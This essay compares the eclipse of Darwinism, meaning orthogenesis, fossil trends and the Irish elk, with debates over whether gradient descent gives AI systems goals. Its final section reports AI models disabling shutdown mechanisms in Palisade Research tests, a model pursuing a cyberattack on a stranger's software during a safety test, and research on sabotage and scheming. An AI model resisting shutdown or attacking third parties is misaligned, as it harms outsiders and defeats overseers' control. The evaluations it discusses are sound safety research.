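# What the eclipse of Darwinism teaches about reading purpose into optimization processes

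## The eclipse of Darwinism, gradient descent and three claims about direction

The eclipse of Darwinism was a period, roughly 1880 to 1920, when most biologists accepted that species had evolved but doubted that natural selection was the main cause. Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length in *On the Origin of Species* a year later. By the early 1870s most naturalists accepted evolution, but many thought the history of life had a direction that selection could not explain. They looked for the source of this direction in inner trends, the efforts of animals or a life force. By about 1950 nearly all biologists had dropped these theories and returned to selection, now combined with genetics.

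A related dispute exists about artificial intelligence. Engineers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers in small steps so that the system's output scores better. Some researchers argue that this gives the systems goals of their own, and others reply that this view attributes a human trait to arithmetic. As in evolution, the process improves something through many small steps that nobody individually chooses, and its products look purposeful. Because the biologists' dispute is largely over, we can see which of their arguments about purpose held up.

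### Why natural selection lost favour

Vernon Kellogg, a Stanford entomologist who thought well of selection and surveyed its critics, is a good source on the state of opinion. His *Darwinism To-Day* (1907) reduced the theory to three observable facts and three inferences. The facts are that organisms multiply geometrically, the young of a single brood differ slightly, and offspring resemble their parents. The inferences are that individuals compete because there is too little food and room for all of them, that those with helpful differences are more likely to live long enough to breed, and that their offspring inherit those differences. In Kellogg's illustration, ten of a thousand young survive to reproduce. Their own thousand young vary around the improved condition, and again ten survive. After many rounds the species fits its surroundings closely, although the process involves no foresight.

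Kellogg judged that selection, as a sufficient explanation of evolution, stood "seriously discredited in the biological world", but he added that no rival had won considerable acceptance either. Doubts about selection did not extend to evolution itself. Kellogg knew of only one biologist of recognised position, Albert Fleischmann at Erlangen, who publicly denied that species descend from other species.

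The objections were serious, and heredity seemed to be the worst difficulty. Darwin, like most of his contemporaries, supposed that offspring blend the characters of their parents, and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute a rare improvement. A plant two inches taller than its neighbours must breed with an average plant, so its offspring stand one inch taller and their offspring half an inch. After ten generations the advantage is about a five-hundredth of an inch, which leaves selection almost nothing to act on. The physicist Lord Kelvin also calculated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that the planet was on the order of 100 million years old, which seemed far too short for slow change by tiny steps.

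Other critics drew their objections from the organisms themselves. A slight difference in the length of a bone hardly seemed enough to decide whether an animal lived or died, and many of the differences between species had no visible use. A complex organ such as the eye needs many parts that work together, so the right variations would have to appear at the right time, over and over. Some structures had apparently grown past the point of usefulness. Much of this criticism rested on the complaint that selection, like a sieve, only removes things, which left unexplained what had produced the useful variants.

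In a defence of Darwinism that Kellogg summarised, the German zoologist Ludwig Plate argued that selection always acts on many variants at once, and that quite different combinations of small differences can bring the same advantage, so selection does not depend on one particular lucky change. But Plate also fell back on the inheritance of characters acquired through use, and Kellogg noticed similar concessions in nearly all the defences.

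Two of the strongest objections rested on false premises about heredity and the age of the Earth, rather than about selection itself. Parents pass on discrete genes instead of blending their hereditary material, so a trait can vanish for a generation and return undiluted. Radioactivity, which Kelvin did not know about, removed the basis for a young Earth. Biologists of the 1890s could not have known either fact, so they had reason to doubt selection, though distaste also played a part. Many people disliked a theory in which survival depended so much on luck and an animal born with the wrong variation could do nothing about it.

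### The rivals, and where they put direction

*Orthogenesis* was the theory that lineages evolve along definite lines set by causes inside the organism. The zoologist Theodor Eimer argued for it from the markings of butterflies, and many palaeontologists argued for it from series of fossils. On this view, a trend continues whether or not its results benefit the animal. Orthogenesis depends on *directed variation*, variation that arises more often in some directions than in others before selection acts.

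*Neo-Lamarckism* was the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired in life, above all through use and effort, and that this inheritance drives evolution. Its supporters kept this one element of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's system and dropped most of the rest. The American entomologist Alpheus Packard argued that cave insects went blind over generations because they stopped using their eyes, the eyes weakened, and their young inherited the weakness. Part of the theory's appeal was moral, because it held that animals could meet a challenge by changing their habits and pass on what they gained. The psychologist William McDougall was still looking for inherited learning in laboratory rats in the 1920s.

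*Vitalism* is the view that living things depend on a principle beyond physical and chemical mechanisms. Its best-known form was the *élan vital*, or life force, of the philosopher Henri Bergson. Vitalism combined easily with neo-Lamarckism, since an animal that strives seems more than a machine. A fourth rival, mutationism, was the view that new species appear in sudden jumps. Its leading advocate was the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries.

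Most supporters of the rival theories objected to natural selection because they thought it was blind and merely negative, so they did not mistake it for a purposeful agent. Since they also believed that evolution had a direction, they had to find the source of that direction elsewhere, in the variations themselves, the animal's effort, or a life force. Supporters of orthogenesis mostly denied that their directional trends served any purpose. They pointed to harmful trends, such as the growth of the extinct Irish elk's huge antlers, because selection could not have produced a harmful trend, and such a trend did not look like part of a benevolent plan. The American zoologist Charles Otis Whitman rejected purpose outright and claimed only that the range of variation was limited. Kellogg ended *Darwinism To-Day* by suggesting an automatic cause of variability that would be "purposive but not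 purposeful".

Those who read progress into Darwin's theory were often its supporters. *Revisiting the Eclipse of Darwinism* (Bowler, 2005) describes how a public already enthusiastic about progress took over the *Origin* and treated the struggle for existence either as a spur to self-improvement or as a way of clearing out failures. Asa Gray, Darwin's chief supporter among American botanists, went further and suggested that God might guide the variations on which selection acts. Historians can easily miss this because people tend to assume that any theory involving struggle must be Darwinian (Bowler, 2009). So whether someone accepted selection is a poor guide to whether they mistakenly saw purpose in evolution.

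The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1859 | Darwin publishes *On the Origin of Species*. |
| 1883 | August Weismann argues that changes to the body cannot reach the reproductive cells, which would rule out neo-Lamarckism. |
| 1898 | Eimer publishes a book on orthogenesis and the "impotence" of natural selection. |
| 1900 | De Vries and others rediscover Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. |
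| 1901 | De Vries publishes the mutation theory. |
| 1907 | Kellogg surveys the attack on selection; Bergson publishes *Creative Evolution*. |
| 1910s | Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory shows that genes lie along the chromosomes. |
| 1918–1932 | Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright work out mathematically how selection acts on Mendelian genes. |
| 1937 | Theodosius Dobzhansky connects this mathematics with variation in wild populations. |
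| 1942 | Julian Huxley names both the "modern synthesis" and the "eclipse" before it. |
| 1944 | George Gaylord Simpson argues that the fossil record fits the new theory. |

The *modern synthesis* joined Mendelian genetics and natural selection into one theory between about 1918 and 1950. It did not follow smoothly from the rediscovery of Mendel's work. The first geneticists studied large, discrete differences in the laboratory, where the environment exerted little pressure, and several of them, including Morgan, began as critics of selection. Genetics therefore weakened the case for neo-Lamarckism well before it strengthened the case for Darwinism. The biologist Ernst Mayr, looking back over the textbooks, judged that seeing selection as the most important factor in evolution was still a minority view in 1930.

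### Whether "eclipse" is a fair name

Huxley, a zoologist whose grandfather Thomas Henry Huxley had been Darwin's most combative ally, popularised the phrase in a book that celebrated the synthesis. The word "eclipse" implies that natural selection had been widely accepted before it declined, which historians have disputed. Peter Bowler borrowed the phrase for the title of a 1983 book but later came to doubt it. On the later view, Darwin was a catalyst whose *Origin* converted scientists to evolution, but in a progressive and rather un-Darwinian form, and selection became central only after a second revolution, brought by genetics. If that is right, selection had not won much favour before the supposed eclipse. *Eclipsing the Eclipse?* (Meulendijks, 2021) reports that Bowler conceded in a 1992 preface that technically there may have been no eclipse at all.

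Mark Largent, another historian, objected to the eclipse metaphor in 2009 because it makes the synthesis look like the natural return of the light and so dismisses a generation of biologists as people in the dark. Largent also suspected that the break in the story served Huxley's generation by letting them leave behind the association of evolution with eugenics and imperialism. Largent proposed replacing "eclipse" with "interphase", the long stretch in a cell's life during which it prepares to divide.

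Meulendijks refutes the suspicion about eugenics by pointing out that most of the founders of the synthesis took an active interest in eugenics themselves. Huxley instead wanted to get rid of religious and collectivist readings of evolution. Wagner (2022), in *The Liminal Nature of the “Eclipse of Darwinism” as a Critical Phase*, observes that Largent's case for "interphase" relies on Kellogg, a Darwinian, and relegates the non-Darwinian theories to popular science. That removes the gap in the story by leaving out one side of a real scientific disagreement. Wagner similarly complains that Bowler's account leaves Darwin out of nineteenth-century science.

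Meulendijks also argues that Britain and the United States showed few signs of an eclipse, and that historians have mistaken a German quarrel over Ernst Haeckel, the zoologist who made evolution into something close to a world-view, for a general decline. Kellogg partly supports this, reporting that in 1907 German professors were the most active critics, the English mostly stood by Darwin, and little of the uproar had reached American print. But he also counted critics in Holland, Russia, Italy, France and the United States, and judged that a major part of the current general literature on evolution was anti-Darwinian. The Americans also had their own school of neo-Lamarckian palaeontologists, so the eclipse seems to have extended beyond Germany. According to the historian Larson, biologists were already speaking of selection's eclipse or demise by 1900, so Huxley did not invent the sense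 of decline in 1942.

The dispute over the eclipse metaphor continues. Ceccarelli's *Branching Darwinisms* (2026) traces the metaphor's rise and fall and, according to the description on AbeBooks, concludes that it is no longer useful because evolutionary studies in these decades were diverse traditions that branched and specialised, not a single programme that collapsed. Much of the disagreement is about what "Darwinism" means. As *Defining Darwinism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) notes, the word's meaning has changed over time, so readers easily put the modern sense into older debates. Larson's sensible remedy is to write "natural selection" for the mechanism and "evolution" for descent with modification. With the terms separated, there is little doubt that around 1900 a great many competent biologists believed in evolution and saw a direction in it, but did not believe that selection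 could be the source of that direction. This is the fact that matters for the comparison with AI.

### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that stand for, say, the words of a question, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and puts out other numbers that stand for an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called *weights*. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. Training is the process of finding better weights.

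Engineers measure how bad the output is with the *loss*, a single number that gets smaller as the errors get smaller. Suppose a toy network has one weight and multiplies whatever it receives by that weight. If the weight is 2, the input is 3, and the correct answer is 12, the network puts out 6, which is 6 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 36. The loss falls steeply as the weight rises, so the training program raises the weight a little, say to 2.36. The output becomes 7.08 and the loss drops to about 24. The program then repeats the calculation from the new weight. As the weight gets closer to 4, the slope flattens and the steps shrink.

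Gradient descent does this for all the weights together. The program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone changed slightly. It then shifts every weight by a small amount, most where the slope is steepest, so that together the shifts move in the direction that most reduces the current error. Then it takes another batch of examples and repeats the process, perhaps millions of times. The calculation uses only the slope at the present position, with no representation of the finished network.

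In *pretraining*, the examples come from an enormous body of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For the passage "The capital of France is", the loss is about 2.3 if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 if it gave 90%. To achieve low loss across all sorts of text, the network needs a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and something like reasoning, and it learns these although nobody programmed them in.

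*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards and does not require a correct answer to copy. The network makes several attempts at a task, and a person or a program scores each attempt with a number, the *reward*. The update changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Loss and reward are together called the *training signal* because they determine how the weights change.

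The word "reward" can mislead because it suggests a treat that the network receives and might come to want. Usually, the reward is a number used to calculate changes to the weights, and the network does not receive it as an input. A network might still come to represent its reward and pursue it, but whether any network does has to be investigated and cannot be inferred from the word.

Natural selection needs a population of variants and works on whatever variants arise. Pretraining has no such population, and the program computes each change in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning looks more like breeding, because the attempts vary, the scorer favours some of them, and the update can only strengthen behaviour that the network has tried. What the network is apt to try depends on its architecture and earlier training. Researchers use the term *inductive bias* for the tendency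 of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This is probably the nearest thing in AI to the directed variation that supporters of orthogenesis were looking for.

### Trend, bias and aim

People who say that evolution or training "has a direction" may mean any of three things. The first is that the outcomes show a trend, with later forms differing from earlier ones in some consistent way. The second is that the source of variation is biased, so that some changes come up more often than others before anything sorts them. The third is that something aims at an end. A trend can occur without biased variation, which can itself occur without an aim.

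The peppered moth shows this in biology. Around Manchester it was a pale, speckled insect until 1848, when collectors recorded a black one. By 1895 about 98% of the moths there were black. Yet a steady supply of black mutations did not cause this trend. Geneticists have traced the black form in Britain to a single mutation, a stretch of DNA that inserted itself into one gene in the early nineteenth century. Birds found pale moths more easily on sooty trees, and when the air grew cleaner the pale form returned. Even if mutation had favoured black, that bias would not have been aimed at camouflage. Mutation biases do exist. At certain sites in mammalian DNA, one chemical letter changes into another roughly ten times as often as letters change elsewhere, because of a chemical reaction that happens whether the result helps the animal or kills it. A moth with such a bias toward black would keep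 producing black offspring even in a clean forest, where birds would pick them off.

In AI, a chatbot's answers often get longer when engineers train it on human ratings. Suppose the network's attempts at a question run to 80, 100 and 120 words, evenly spread around its current average, and raters tend to prefer the longest. The update makes long answers more probable, so the next attempts centre on a higher figure. After many rounds the average has risen a long way, with no bias toward length in the attempts themselves. There might also be such a bias, if the pretraining text contained more elaboration than terseness and the network drifted toward long answers even before anyone rated them. But this still wouldn't show that the network aims at length. It might only have acquired a habit of adding a summary or a second example in the places where raters liked one.

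Showing that a network has an aim would require evidence of a goal or a drive. A *goal* here is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour toward it in varied circumstances. A network with the goal of giving long answers would represent length internally, and if an instruction ruled out summaries, it would find another way to pad. A *drive* is a standing disposition to bring about one kind of outcome across many different tasks. A network with a drive toward length would write longer programs and poems as well as longer answers. Both differ from a *function*, which is the effect for which selection or training kept a trait. A trait can have a function without representing anything, as the heart does in pumping blood.

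It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that something has no goals because the process that made it had none. Natural selection aims at nothing, but the wolves it produced have goals, and will leave a trail and circle round to cut off an elk. Similarly, gradient descent only follows the local slope, but this is a fact about the training procedure and leaves open whether the trained network has goals.

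The question is whether training gives a network goals or drives, and what would count as evidence that it does. Observed behaviour is the obvious starting point, but the moth and the chatbot show that a trend establishes little without a comparison. An experimenter can train a second network identically except for the reward in question and see whether the disposition still appears, or block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the network finds another. The experimenter can also look inside the network for a state that represents the outcome, alter it, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Biologists had to take much the same steps before they could say what was wrong with orthogenesis and neo-Lamarckism. They began with a series of results that all seemed to point the same way, as people studying AI systems often do.

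## Fossil series and the case for orthogenesis

The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word "orthogenesis" in 1893, from the Greek for "straight" and "origin", and Eimer made it famous five years later with *On Orthogenesis*. Eimer was writing against August Weismann, who went further than Darwin and credited natural selection with every trait, however trivial. To refute Weismann, a critic needed only examples of useless traits, preferably a series of forms in which each carried a useless change a little further. Fossils were especially valuable because the order of the rock layers showed the order in which the forms had lived.

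### Eimer's definite directions

Eimer arranged related butterflies and lizards by their markings and kept finding the same succession. Lengthwise stripes broke up into spots, the spots merged into crossbars, and the crossbars gave way to a plain colour. He saw no advantage in most of these changes and concluded that organisms develop in a few definite directions "without the least regard for utility", through purely physiological causes that he called organic growth.

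*Orthogenesis and “Runaway Evolution”*, a reading for students at the Université catholique de Louvain, includes extracts from Eimer's book that contain two arguments against Darwin. Eimer first argued that selection can shape a species only if it always has many kinds of variation to choose among. He believed that variation runs in only a few directions, and that these directions shape the species while selection plays a minor role. His second argument was that selection "can under no circumstances create anything new", because it works on existing material and cannot favour a trait until the trait is already useful. He still accepted that selection could remove downright injurious traits and strengthen useful ones. He even held that no absolutely injurious character could last, so the later idea that a lineage's own trend could drive it to extinction goes further than he did.

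The argument about creating anything new leaves out repetition. As in Kellogg's example, each generation varies around the condition the last one reached, so selection keeps changing the material it works on. The argument about supply is better, but it depends on a factual claim that a butterfly collection cannot settle. If every species in a series lacks some pattern, that pattern may never arise, or it may arise often and birds eat the butterflies that have it. To tell these apart, someone has to breed the animals and count how the offspring differ from their parents before anything removes them. Eimer's species also all lived at the same time, so he had no dates to support the order from stripes to plain colour, which was partly his own arrangement.

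None of this involved purpose. The Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli had proposed in 1884 that living matter contains a perfecting principle that pushes lineages toward greater complexity. Eimer agreed that variation ran along definite lines but rejected the perfecting principle. He thought these lines did not have to lead to anything better, and he attributed them to influences such as climate and food acting on the body's constitution. He was claiming that the source of variation was biased, which could have been true. By about 1910 most supporters of orthogenesis also assumed some physical cause. When they went wrong, they had usually inferred a bias from a trend, and only sometimes an aim.

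### Cope, Hyatt and Osborn

The American palaeontologists differed more among themselves. Edward Drinker Cope believed in definite lines of growth, but he also thought that use and effort played a large part. He believed that an animal's consciousness helped choose the habits that led to new structures, which came much closer to giving evolution an aim. Biologists still use the name Cope's rule for the tendency of lineages to evolve larger bodies over time.

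Alpheus Hyatt studied ammonites, extinct squid relatives with coiled shells, and compared the history of a lineage to the life of an individual. He thought a group passed through youth and maturity, then an old age in which its shells uncoiled or lost their ornament before it died out. If so, uncoiled shells should mean that a group was close to extinction. But uncoiled ammonites arose more than once, and some groups of them flourished for tens of millions of years.

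Henry Fairfield Osborn, president of the American Museum of Natural History, built much of his case on titanotheres, rhinoceros-like mammals that died out about 34 million years ago. The earliest were small and hornless, and some of the last were as big as elephants and had a pair of blunt bony horns above the nose. Osborn reported that the horns had begun independently in several lines, at the same place on the skull, as bumps too small to be useful. He thought that selection could not have favoured a useless bump and that chance was unlikely to have repeated it. So he inferred that the lines had inherited from their common ancestor a tendency to vary in that direction.

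Separate lines could also evolve the same horns if they all inherited a growth rule that ties horn size to body size. Each line would then develop horns once its animals grew large enough, and the question would be why body size increased. Oscar Sanisidro and colleagues examined this in 2023 using the titanothere family tree and estimates of the animals' mass. New species showed no consistent tendency to be larger than their ancestors, but larger species were less likely to go extinct. This difference in survival produced a steep trend toward larger bodies, even though the changes in size had no preferred direction.

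By the 1930s many geneticists considered orthogenesis outdated. The botanist Robert Griggs defended it in *The course of evolution*, a 1938 talk to the Paleontological Society of Washington. Critics said that it substituted a name for an explanation and discouraged further thought, and Griggs agreed that it deserved contempt to the extent that this was true. He proposed to set aside the mystical versions, admit that nobody knew the cause, and map the trends anyway. He complained that geneticists who granted that trends existed but declined to study them "smugly withdraw to their milk bottles", meaning the bottles in which they bred fruit flies.

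Griggs had a point, since an observation can be valid even when its cause is unknown. But his own trends show how easily such observations can mislead. He listed animals by their number of vertebrae, from a lamprey with perhaps 400, through a cod with 52, to a human with 33, and gave similar lists for teeth, gill arches and the parts of flowers. He then warned that nobody should take these lists for actual lines of descent. This weakens his case more than he allowed, because living species sorted from most vertebrae to fewest will show a decline whatever happened in their history, and the person making the list chooses which species to include. Snakes, which can have more than 300 vertebrae, descend from lizards with far fewer.

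### The horse series

Horse fossils did come in chronological order. The first known horses, about 55 million years old, were the size of a small dog, with four toes on each front foot, three on each hind foot, and low-crowned teeth suited to leaves. The living horse is large, runs on one toe per foot, and grinds grass with tall teeth. The Yale palaeontologist Othniel Marsh arranged the intermediate limbs and teeth in a row in the 1870s, and museums displayed versions of it for decades.

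*Evolution of the Family Equidae, Subfamily Equinae* (Cirilli, Machado and colleagues, 2022) traces how palaeontologists questioned and redrew the straight line. James Gidley disputed it soon after 1900. Osborn chose not to argue about ancestry and instead documented the variety of the museum's fossil horses in 1918. William Diller Matthew later drew ten stages from *Eohippus*, a small early horse, to the modern genus *Equus*, but Cirilli and colleagues point out that these were grades of anatomy. A grade is a level of development that several lines may reach, so a series of grades need not be a sequence of ancestors and descendants.

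George Gaylord Simpson made the branching picture standard with *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944) and *Horses* (1951). In his account, traits that seemed to change together in the row of fossils had changed at different times and rates, and in some branches not at all. Horses ate leaves for more than half of their history. When grassland spread, some branches developed tall teeth while others went on browsing. Many lines kept three toes until they died out, and several became smaller. A force inside all horses that shrank the side toes would explain very little, because it must have had no effect on most of the three-toed branches.

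Later finds have added more branches to the horse family tree. Cirilli and colleagues recognise 114 valid species of horses from the last 5.3 million years alone. Several older American lineages lived alongside *Equus* for part of that time, and in Eurasia and Africa *Equus* shared the land with three-toed horses called hipparions from about 2.6 million years ago. One small American relative of the hipparions, *Nannippus peninsulatus*, weighed about 60 kilograms and seems to have run on a single toe, as *Equus* does. Both were built for fast running, so such a foot was useful to both lineages. That shared use could explain the similarity without the built-in trend that an orthogeneticist could have seen in it. *Nannippus* also evolved this foot without becoming large.

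The old series looked straight mainly because of how people had chosen its members. *Equus* is the only surviving genus of horses. Anyone who starts from *Equus* and works backwards, taking one form from each layer of rock, will get a single line no matter how much the family tree branched. If *Nannippus* had survived instead, the same method would have shown horses growing for a while and then shrinking.

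Griggs had demanded that believers in selection prove that each slight reduction of the side toes was useful enough to matter. That was a fair demand, and the branching pattern of horse evolution does not meet it. But the pattern means that biologists have to explain changes in particular branches rather than a trend common to all horses, and they can compare those changes with what the animals ate and how they ran.

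### The Irish elk and the growth of antlers

The Irish elk, a giant deer, was the favourite example of a trend that had gone too far. Its antlers could weigh 40 kilograms and spread three and a half metres. They looked like poor weapons, since antlers suited to fighting tend to be either light and sharp or heavy and compact, and they must have been a burden to carry. In the orthogenetic account, once the deer's ancestors began to vary toward larger antlers, they could not reverse the trend, and the antlers grew until they drove the species extinct.

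Darwin had a possible answer in what he called correlation of growth, the observation that some parts of the body change together. If large deer escaped predators better, selection might have enlarged the body, and the antlers might have grown larger as a result. As the Louvain text recounts, Eimer reasonably asked why selection had not broken the link. Darwinians could not answer because they did not know how the link worked.

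Julian Huxley gave the idea a mathematical form in *Problems of Relative Growth* (1932), the book that, according to Extinct (2023), a blog on the philosophy of palaeontology, started the study of *allometry*, the way in which the proportions of a body change with its size. Huxley's formula is

y = b·x^k

where x is the size of the body, y is the size of the part, and b is a constant that fixes the scale. The exponent k does the interesting work. When k is 1, the part keeps its share of the body. When k is more than 1, the part grows faster than the body.

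Suppose k is 2, so that antler size varies as the square of body size. If a lineage of deer becomes 20% larger, its antlers become 44% larger, since 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. If the body doubles, the antlers quadruple. Neither heredity nor selection has to favour larger antlers for their own sake. They are a by-product of the larger body, and selection can still favour that body as long as its advantages outweigh the disadvantages of the antlers. Simpson and other founders of the modern synthesis took this as the reply to orthogenesis, and it went into nearly every textbook on evolution.

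The Irish elk became a textbook example without measurements. Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist who supplied them in 1974, complained that "no one has ever generated any quantitative data about it". He measured 79 skulls and sets of antlers, and found that among adult Irish elk antler size rose more than two and a half times as fast as skull length. When he compared species, the Irish elk's antlers were about as large as the trend among its relatives predicted for an animal of its size. These results seemed to support the textbook account.

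But Gould saw that the textbook conclusion did not follow. The formula relating antler size to body size is the same whichever of the two selection favours. Selection may have enlarged the antlers as a side effect of enlarging the body, or the reverse, or it may have favoured both. Biologists had assumed that the body came first because they thought of antlers as weapons and had therefore already decided that these were harmful. But deer often settle rank and win mates by display, without a serious fight. A fallow deer has to turn its head to show the flat of its antlers, whereas the Irish elk showed the whole surface when it looked straight ahead. Gould concluded that the antlers were "advantageous in themselves". Biologists who gave the standard reply to orthogenesis had therefore accepted their opponents' least examined premise, that the antlers were useless, and had only proposed a different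 cause for them.

Even the trend across species now looks doubtful. Gould relied on published figures for deer other than the Irish elk, and many of those figures came from trophy hunters. His shoulder height of 91.0 centimetres for the fallow deer apparently goes back to a remark that it stood "about 3 feet". Tsuboi, Kopperud and colleagues (2024), in *Antler Allometry, the Irish Elk and Gould Revisited*, instead used 568 museum specimens of 57 kinds of deer and calculated antler volume from dozens of photographs of each skull. The Irish elk's antlers averaged 25.5 litres, about twice the volume of the next largest, the Alaskan moose's.

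Whether that is too much depends on the comparison. The trend across the whole deer family predicts 25.3 litres for a deer of that size, so the elk is almost exactly average. The trend across the true deer, the narrower group that Gould used, predicts 17.5 litres, and the elk is almost 50% above it. (Leave the elk itself out when fitting the line, and it stands more than 100% above.)

The stronger evidence comes from within a single species. If a rule of growth forces large deer to have disproportionately large antlers, then larger adults of the same species should have them too. Among the two dozen adult Irish elk that Tsuboi and colleagues measured, skull length explained about 1% of the variation in antler length. They also found species far from the overall trend, such as the extinct deer *Eucladoceros*, which had more than twice the predicted antler volume. A Japanese giant deer about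 as large as the Irish elk had only about 8 litres, though that figure comes from one damaged specimen. Tsuboi and colleagues therefore reject the idea that body size dictated the antlers. Eimer had asked why selection did not break the link between the two, but evolution appears to have broken it repeatedly.

The last part of the legend is that the antlers killed the species. People had repeated this for well over a century when Moen, Pastor and Cohen (1999), in *Antler growth and extinction of Irish elk*, observed that nobody had quantified how growing the antlers affected the animal's physiology. They built a simulation to do so. Gould blamed the changing climate at the end of the last ice age. Antlers that were an advantage on rich open grassland could become ruinous when food ran short, and selection could not have prepared the deer for that.

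### Trends with and without a drive

In some cases people chose the series badly or misread what a trait was used for. But even if the record is complete and the average size in a group did rise, this could have happened in two ways, as the biologist Daniel McShea showed in 1994. In a *driven* trend, something pushes lineages upward over the whole range of sizes. In a *passive* trend, there is no such push, and the average rises because the group started near a lower limit and could spread only upward.

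Imagine many lineages that all start at size 0, the smallest possible for their kind of animal. At each step a lineage moves one unit up or down with equal chance, except that at 0 it can only move up. After one step all the lineages are at 1. After two steps half are at 0 and half are at 2, so the average is still 1. After four steps it is 1.5. After a large number of steps n, the average is about √(2n/π), or about 8 after 100 steps. Just over half of the lineages are then at 6 or below, while about one in eighteen has reached 20 or more. A museum that displayed the largest species of each period would show a long, steady climb, even though every lineage above the minimum size was equally likely to grow or shrink at each step.

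A real drive can produce the same average. If there is no limit and each step has a 54% probability of going up and a 46% probability of going down, the average gain is 0.08 per step, or again 8 after 100 steps. The average alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so McShea looked at other features of the record.

One way to distinguish a drive toward larger size from a passive spread is to check whether the smallest forms survive. A strong drive shifts the whole range upward, so the small species disappear, whereas a passive spread leaves them in place. Life has produced whales and redwoods, but bacteria are still here and very small, which fits a passive spread. This check can miss a weak drive, which may leave some small species behind.

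A more direct test compares ancestors with their own descendants, using only pairs well away from the limit. With no drive, increases and decreases should be about equally common. The test requires good family trees and sometimes many pairs. Reliably distinguishing a bias of 54 to 46, like the one above, from chance would take at least several hundred pairs.

McShea added a test that requires no fossils. A researcher takes a small group of related species from the far end of the range, where the limit cannot affect them, and examines the shape of their size distribution. That distribution should have a long upper tail if a drive acts everywhere, but not if the limit alone stretched the full range toward large sizes.

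The results of such tests are mixed. McShea measured how much the vertebrae along the backbone differ from one another in several lineages of mammals, and found no general tendency for descendants to be more complex than their ancestors. But body size did tend to increase. Bruce MacFadden compared 24 pairs of ancestral and descendant horse species and found that size had increased in 19 of them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 19 or more increases would occur about once in 300 tries. John Alroy found that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9% larger than their ancestors. This evidence supports Cope's view of size, at least in mammals, so it would be wrong to dismiss every trend as an illusion.

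Still, calling a trend "driven" in McShea's sense doesn't identify its cause. Larger mammals may have escaped predators more often or won more fights, generation after generation, in which case selection caused the trend. Plate called this *orthoselection*. Biased variation could also produce a driven trend. Whether it can steer evolution against or alongside selection is a question for population genetics, since a fossil series records only the combined result of variation and selection.

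The mistake was therefore to infer an inner drive from a trend without checking how the cases had been chosen, whether the trait was a by-product of something else, whether a limit had left only one direction open, and whether the trait had an unnoticed use. If an inner drive caused the trend, the trend should appear in lineages chosen without regard to how they ended, and it should be as strong far from a limit as near one. It should also continue when body size, or whatever else usually changes with the trait, stays the same, and when the trait doesn't benefit the organisms that have it. Even if a fossil series met all these conditions, the decisive evidence would have to come from a breeder, who could count which variations arise before selection acts on them.

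## What the observed behaviour of AI systems shows about their motives

The AI counterpart of a fossil series is a collection of incidents and tests in which systems did striking things. People infer motives from the outcomes, much as Osborn inferred an inherited tendency from the horns of titanotheres. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) describes the continued attack as a lack of mercy, which is a character trait.

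Such cases have at least four possible explanations. The model may have a drive, for instance to keep itself running or to finish whatever it has started. The action may be a by-product of persistence, since reinforcement learning rewards persistence on hard tasks and a model may then keep going when it should have stopped. The model may have misread its instructions, or the instructions may have been unclear. Or the model may be imitating a character, since its pretraining text includes plenty of fiction about rebellious computers and hackers' accounts of their exploits.

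A model might have a drive to persist, and its attack on a stranger might be a by-product of that drive, just as selection might favour a large body in deer and enlarge the antlers along with it. Still, the explanations predict different results when the situation changes. If unclear instructions caused the behaviour, clear ones should end it. If a drive to keep running caused it, it should appear even when the model has no task left to finish. If the model was imitating a familiar story, the behaviour should depend on how closely the scene resembles that story.

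### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a few simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Many people took the behaviour as a sign of self-preservation.

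Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same test that July. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked, which treated the maths problems as the main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. The instructions to finish the problems and to allow shutdown conflicted, and neither was given priority. When the researchers added that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

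This result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction in that test. It does not show that the models had no goal, because a model whose goal was to complete its assigned task would also stop resisting once the added sentence changed that task.

Palisade then varied the wording in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, in the worst case 97% of the time, so ambiguity about whether they were allowed to cannot be the whole explanation. Models also resisted more often when told they would never run again. This might indicate self-preservation, but that wording also makes the scene more like a story about a doomed computer. And a model that only aimed to finish the problems would lose more from a permanent shutdown than from a temporary one.

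Researchers can also look for self-preservation by threatening a model with replacement. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) varied this threat along with other conditions, such as how much autonomy the model had, and found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested. A general drive for self-preservation would probably have shown up in these tests too, unless the models recognised that they were being tested.

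### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, made a broader criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that this research was repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1970s.

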